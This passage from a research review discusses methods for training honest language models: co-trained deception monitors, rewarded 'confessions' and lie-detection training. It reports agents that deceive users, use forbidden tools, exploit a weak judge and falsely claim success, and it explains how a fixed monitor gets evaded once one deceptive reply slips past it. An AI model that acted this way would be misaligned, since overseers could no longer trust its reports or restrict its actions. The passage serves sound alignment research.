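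The blind spot in the DolusChat experiments is also artificial. Every lie contradicts a fact in the prompt, so a monitor that read the text could catch it, and the cheap labeller is fooled only because the formula is written that way. The experiments show the effect of training with a check of known accuracy, but they can't show that a detector would reach that accuracy on work that experts struggle to judge.

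### A monitor that keeps learning

A model can learn to get around a check that never changes. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the monitor, a model that checks the agent, along with the agent itself. The monitor reads everything the agent did and writes a critique that names any deceptive behaviour, quotes the evidence and explains how the two are connected. A third model, the verifier, stays fixed and judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. Confirmed accusations raise the monitor's reward and lower the agent's.

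Their theory builds on the gap J_obs(π) − J(π), the amount by which a policy looks better than it is. Write Δ(π) for this gap, V(π) for the average score of confirmed accusations against policy π, and λ for the size of the penalty. With a perfect verifier and an honest best policy π*, honesty wins if every deceptive policy satisfies

λ · V(π) > Δ(π) − Δ(π*)

The penalty must exceed what the agent gains by looking better than it is. An imperfect verifier can still suffice if the penalty remains large enough despite its errors. A wrong verdict turns a score of +c into −c or the reverse, an error of 2c. The theorem allows an average error of up to c/2, so the verifier must be wrong less than 25% of the time on any such critique.

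The researchers tested agents on three tasks. In the role-play task, the agent had a hidden mistake or motive, and a user asked about it. In the search task, it had access to a forbidden tool that supplied correct answers. In the shopping task, it had access to two restricted tools that made purchases easier. Training to reduce deception started from agents that had already learned to deceive. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

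| Training | Deceptive replies in role-play | Used the forbidden search tool | Search tasks solved without it | Shopping tasks completed within the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.0% | 0.1% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor that writes critiques | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
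| Updated monitor | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

The fixed monitor that gives a verdict is the clearest example of a check that stops working. In role-play, the deception rate fell at first, then rose sharply as training continued against the same monitor. Use of the forbidden search tool followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues explain that once one deceptive response gets past the monitor, training reinforces it until it dominates. A developer who stopped measuring after the first drop would have concluded that the monitor worked.

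Updating the monitor prevented this. Even a monitor with 3 billion parameters, much less capable than the agent, kept deception at 5.6% in role-play. The closest comparison is the monitor that writes critiques but is never updated, which is its only difference from the successful method.

The role-play results are noisier than the table suggests, with margins of error of roughly 7 to 29 points for Qwen3-8B. They also don't fit the researchers' statement that training on task reward drove deception to nearly 100% in every task, because in role-play this training lowered deception in both Qwen models and raised it only in Gemma. The search task gives better evidence that unchecked rewards cause the behaviour. Qwen3-8B hardly ever used the forbidden tool before training and always used it afterwards.

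Since the monitor sees the whole record, this method nearly removes the blind spot caused by missing information in these three tasks. The remaining weakness is the verifier. Without a simple check that quoted evidence appears in the record, the verifier accepted 51% of bad critiques, and the agent went back to the forbidden tool almost every time. In the full design, all three models tested as verifiers had error rates below 25%, although one rejected 24.3% of valid critiques. These error rates are averages, while the theorem's limit applies to the worst case, so they don't guarantee honesty.

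Using the updated monitor did not reduce task performance in search or shopping, where it gave the highest rate of success within the rules. In role-play, the reward model's score was lower than after training on task reward alone (2.41 against 3.16), but lies can inflate that score. The method also requires developers to train and run a second model. It might not help much with work that neither the monitor nor the verifier can judge, such as a long proof with a subtle error.

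### Rewarding an honest report separately

These methods all try to catch misleading answers. Another approach is to reward the model for pointing out the problem itself. A single reward for the whole job can discourage this because, as Smyth and colleagues note, graders may rate a report that admits partial work below one that claims completeness.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers train a model to write a second report, called a confession, after its answer. The confession covers what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A judge gives the confession a separate reward based only on honesty, and the model keeps the reward for its answer even if it cheated to earn it.

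They give the example of a programming problem that the model can solve 10% of the time, but where cheating fools the grader 50% of the time. Cheating therefore earns more reward on the answer. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can back up an honest admission by showing exactly how it cheated, and if the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than denying it.

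An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. Users asked for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to exploit this weakness, so the judge became worse at noticing when an answer broke the rule. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate throughout training, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure. Rewarding confessions separately worked here even though the judge couldn't reliably check the task by itself.

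In the word-count experiment, however, the judge could check a confession once the model had pointed out the fault. Some failures are hard to confirm even after the model admits them. Suppose a judge notices an unmentioned fault only 2% of the time and wrongly rejects an honest explanation of it 10% of the time. A model that stays silent succeeds 98% of the time and one that confesses succeeds 90% of the time, so the reward favours silence. The method needs a judge who can recognise the truth when told it, and the experiment doesn't test what happens without one.

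It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from models lying less. On other tests, training mainly made models more likely to say that bad behaviour had made them fail an objective, instead of saying they were unsure whether it had occurred. This could be because they examined their own behaviour more thoroughly. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a failure when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally. A confession is therefore least useful when the model doesn't know its work is wrong, which is probably common on hard tasks.

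A reward for admissions could also encourage false ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Ordinary models do sometimes invent citations, so some of these admissions may have been true. OpenAI's training, however, had little effect on confessions when no bad behaviour had occurred.

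Confessions add a second report in which the blind spot may be smaller, but they leave the blind spot in the original answer unchanged. Rewarding the confession separately should avoid a direct conflict with the main task, but the post doesn't measure the effect on task performance. Confessions also don't stop a model from cheating, and they don't help a user who never reads them.

Developers can use examples, rather than rewards, to teach models to admit lying. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained models to say whether they had just lied when answering a factual question. Questioning these models then identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of findings that are correct.) Because the training examples have known answers, no rater has to detect the lies. But Chaurasia,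 Tan and Li found that the trained model made more factual mistakes on similar questions.

### When nobody rewards the report

Checking a model's work perfectly is not enough to encourage honesty if the reward ignores what the model says about that work. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program could check exactly. The models had already learned to admit failure. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, so a failed attempt earned the same whether the model admitted failure or falsely claimed success.

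Across twenty runs of the same procedure, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of its failures. It falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects tiny rounding errors, moved the admission rate from 19% to 85%. A blind spot about the answer can't explain the false claims, because the program caught every wrong answer. A rater's blind spot is therefore only one cause of misleading reports, and better checks on answers won't necessarily remove the others.

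In related coding experiments, directly rewarding admissions helped, but only while the model still sometimes made them. Once it stopped, the reward had nothing to reinforce. An honesty reward added late in training may therefore have no effect.

Feng and colleagues also tried applying a KL penalty only to failed attempts, to preserve the honesty the model started with. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this roughly halved the variation between runs, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the share of failures falsely claimed as successes from 27% to 14% and raised the share of puzzles solved by about 7 percentage points. The penalty doesn't help raters check anything they couldn't check before, and it would preserve dishonesty just as well if the starting model were dishonest. But it provides one of the conditions under which lie detectors led to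 honest models. Several current recipes for training reasoning models leave the KL penalty out.

The lie-detector studies usually ran each setting two or three times. That is probably enough to trust a difference between 8% and 93%, but if honesty varied as much between runs as it did on the puzzles, a difference of 10 or 20 points could easily be chance.
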